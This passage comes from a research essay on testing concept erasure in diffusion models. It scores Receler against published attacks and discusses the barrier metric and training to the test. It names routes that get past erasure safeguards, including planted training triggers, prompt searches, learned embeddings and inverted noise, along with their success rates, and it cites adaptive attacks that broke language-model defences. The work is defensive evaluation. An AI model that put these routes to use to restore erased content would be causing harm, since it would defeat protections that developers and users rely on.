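A path counts as **not tested** if nobody tried it, if the base model couldn't produce the concept, if there were too few images to exclude p from the confidence interval, or if the tester ran a standard search without adapting it. A path with a high rate also counts as not tested if the tester supplied pictures and ran no negative control, because the concept may have come from the pictures.

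There are precedents for publishing a table full of "not tested", though evaluators may be reluctant to do so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences for language models, reports only results from attackers who know the defence they face. It states that the researchers couldn't adapt an attack to one of the defences within their budget.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often look for an existence proof, meaning one example that shows a failure is possible. A single picture of a certain actor refutes the claim that a model cannot draw that actor, but it does not refute the claim that the actor appears in at most 1% of images.

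### A scorecard for Receler

Receler is a good case for these rules because it trains against adversarial prompts and did well in several earlier comparisons. The scorecard below uses published results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. To pass, the model must show the erased concept in at most 5% of images and draw other things at least 90% as often as the base model does.

A limit of 5% is lenient, since someone who makes 14 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But results from only ten people or objects can't support a much stricter limit. The limit was also chosen after the results were known, so the scorecard illustrates the rules and can't replace a test planned in advance.

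| Category and access path | Published result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, by name | 0.08% of images | Within the limit |
| Celebrities, trigger planted through training data | 36.3% | Fail |
| Celebrities, trigger planted in the whole U-Net | 19.0% | Fail |
| Celebrities, retention of other people | 67%, base model 92% | Fail |
| Celebrities, prompt search or learned embedding | No figures | Not tested |
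| Objects, by name | 15.0%, worst 50.7% (automobile) | Fail |
| Objects, Ring-A-Bell prompt search | 14.8%, worst 78.9% (automobile) | Fail |
| Objects, learned embedding, white-box | 56.0%, worst 92.0% (dog) | Not tested: no negative control |
| Objects, inverted noise, white-box, empty prompt | 94.4%, worst 100% (automobile) | Not tested: no negative control |
| Objects, retention of the other nine classes | 85%, base model 92% | Close to the limit |
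| Objects, retention of lookalikes | 65%, base model 85% | Fail |
| Nudity, I2P "sexual" prompts | 34 exposed body parts, 931 prompts | Not tested: no rate |
| Nudity, P4D prompt search | 65.5% | Fail |
| All categories, fine-tuning on unrelated pictures | No figures | Not tested |

The celebrity results, the retention figure for the other nine classes, and the count of body parts come from Braun and colleagues. Of the remaining object results, the one for lookalikes comes from Amara and colleagues and the rest come from Weng and colleagues. Li and colleagues ran the P4D search.

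Receler's best result is for erased celebrities prompted by name, who appeared in 2 of 2,500 images. With the correction for correlated images, the upper bound is about 3%, which is within the limit. But the model drew other celebrities correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 92% for the base model. That is 74% of the base model's rate, and the upper bound on this ratio would be about 83% even if each figure came from only 97 independent images. The claim as a whole therefore fails for celebrities, even for a user who only types names.

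The evidence supports a weaker claim, which would pass. The claim is that, on a model whose origin the developer knows, prompts with an erased celebrity's name produce that person in at most 5% of images, while the model draws other celebrities at least 60% as often as it did before the erasure.

The verdict on named objects depends most on the detector. Braun and colleagues found the erased object in 14.3% of images for the same ten classes, but their classifier would find it in 10% by chance. After subtracting chance, the rate was only about 5% of the base model's, which is too close to the limit to call a pass or a fail. The table records a fail because Weng and colleagues' detector found automobiles, ships and frogs in at least a quarter of the images for each class. People should look at those images before anyone treats the verdict as final.

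Without a negative control, the 92% rate for dogs can't count against the erasure method, so the result is "not tested". A developer worried about misuse should still treat the rate as a warning.

The nudity count looks better than it is. The 34 exposed body parts come from at most 34 images, or 3.7% of the total, which gives an upper bound of about 4.8%. If we include the nude images that NudeNet misses, the true rate could be over 8%.

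### Whether some input always exists

Someone who controls every input to a model can probably always find one that brings the erased concept back. If so, every erasure method would fail a test that allows any input, and testing seems pointless. Rusanovsky and colleagues found many samples of starting noise that led the model to generate each erased picture, and concluded that full erasure "may be intractable".

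The objection refutes a claim that no such input exists, which no finite test could confirm. But an input that takes a million attempts to find doesn't refute a claim about a rate within a stated budget. Rusanovsky and colleagues similarly define a concept as forgotten if the model can no longer generate it "with a reasonable likelihood".

Zhu tries to measure that likelihood directly, with a quantity called the barrier:

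barrier = −log P(the model generates the concept)

A program estimates the barrier by nudging the unfinished picture slightly at each denoising step, without changing the model's weights. It searches for the smallest total nudge after which two detectors both find the concept. In the ideal case, a theorem from probability shows that this total equals the barrier. If a small nudge is enough, the model was already likely to generate the concept by itself.

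UCE had an estimated barrier of 3.9 for nudity and produced it in 16.4% of ordinary images, compared with 75.5 and 9.8% for ESD, and 224.5 and 1.4% for RECE. In all 18 pairs of methods that Zhu compared across all concepts, the method with the higher barrier produced the erased concept less often. Eleven of those comparisons were easy because they involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which had left the concept almost intact. So even if nudges can make every erased model produce the concept, the methods differ greatly in how much nudging it takes.

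The estimates are not accurate enough to show that a model meets a limit. When the program searched 2.5 times as long, the estimated barrier for gas pumps after a UCE edit fell from 286 to 152. Zhu therefore uses the barrier only to rank methods.

A high barrier also gives little protection against someone who searches for an input. RECE had the highest barrier for nudity, yet when Li and colleagues attacked it with UnlearnDiffAtk, 72.5% of attempts produced nudity. The objection therefore partly holds, and there may be no current method that would meet a strict limit for downloaded models and long searches. That would be a useful result, because a developer could respond by keeping the weights private or promising less.

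### Training to the test

Once evaluators publish a fixed test, developers can tune their methods until they pass it, and the score stops predicting how the model will do elsewhere. For example, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 language-model defences. Most had looked good in their developers' own evaluations, but none withstood strong attacks adapted to it. In one comparison, human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

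Receler has a milder version of the problem. Its training on adversarial prompts protected it much better against such prompts than against learned embeddings.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by fixing the rules in advance but not the inputs. They would publish the access paths, search budget, detector error rates and both limits, so that developers know what a pass requires. They would choose the concepts, prompts and random seeds only after the developer hands over the finished model. At least one tester should be free to invent a new attack within the budget, because a developer can't train against an attack that doesn't exist yet.

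If the tester designs a different attack for each method, a rate of 20% for one and 30% for another may reflect the attacks more than the methods. A fixed set of probes is therefore better for comparing two methods, while an open search for attacks is better for deciding whether one of them has passed. Evaluators who want to do both need to run both tests and report the results separately.

Developers will also use probes to repair their models, which is reasonable as long as someone else's probe judges the repair. Zhu patched a UCE model using what the barrier search had found, and the share of images with nudity fell from 16.2% to none in 1,500. Random edits of the same size didn't achieve this, and the search had not used the detector that counted the nudity. Finding no nudity in 1,500 images puts the upper bound on its rate at 0.2%, but only for ordinary prompts. A new barrier measurement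 on the patched model would be weak evidence, because the patch removed exactly what that search had found. A prompt search or a learned embedding would be a fairer test.

Hidden inputs make a result harder for others to check, so evaluators should publish the inputs after reporting the verdict and select new ones for the next model. For the explicit category and any prompt that still works on a public service, they can give the full inputs to a second evaluator instead.
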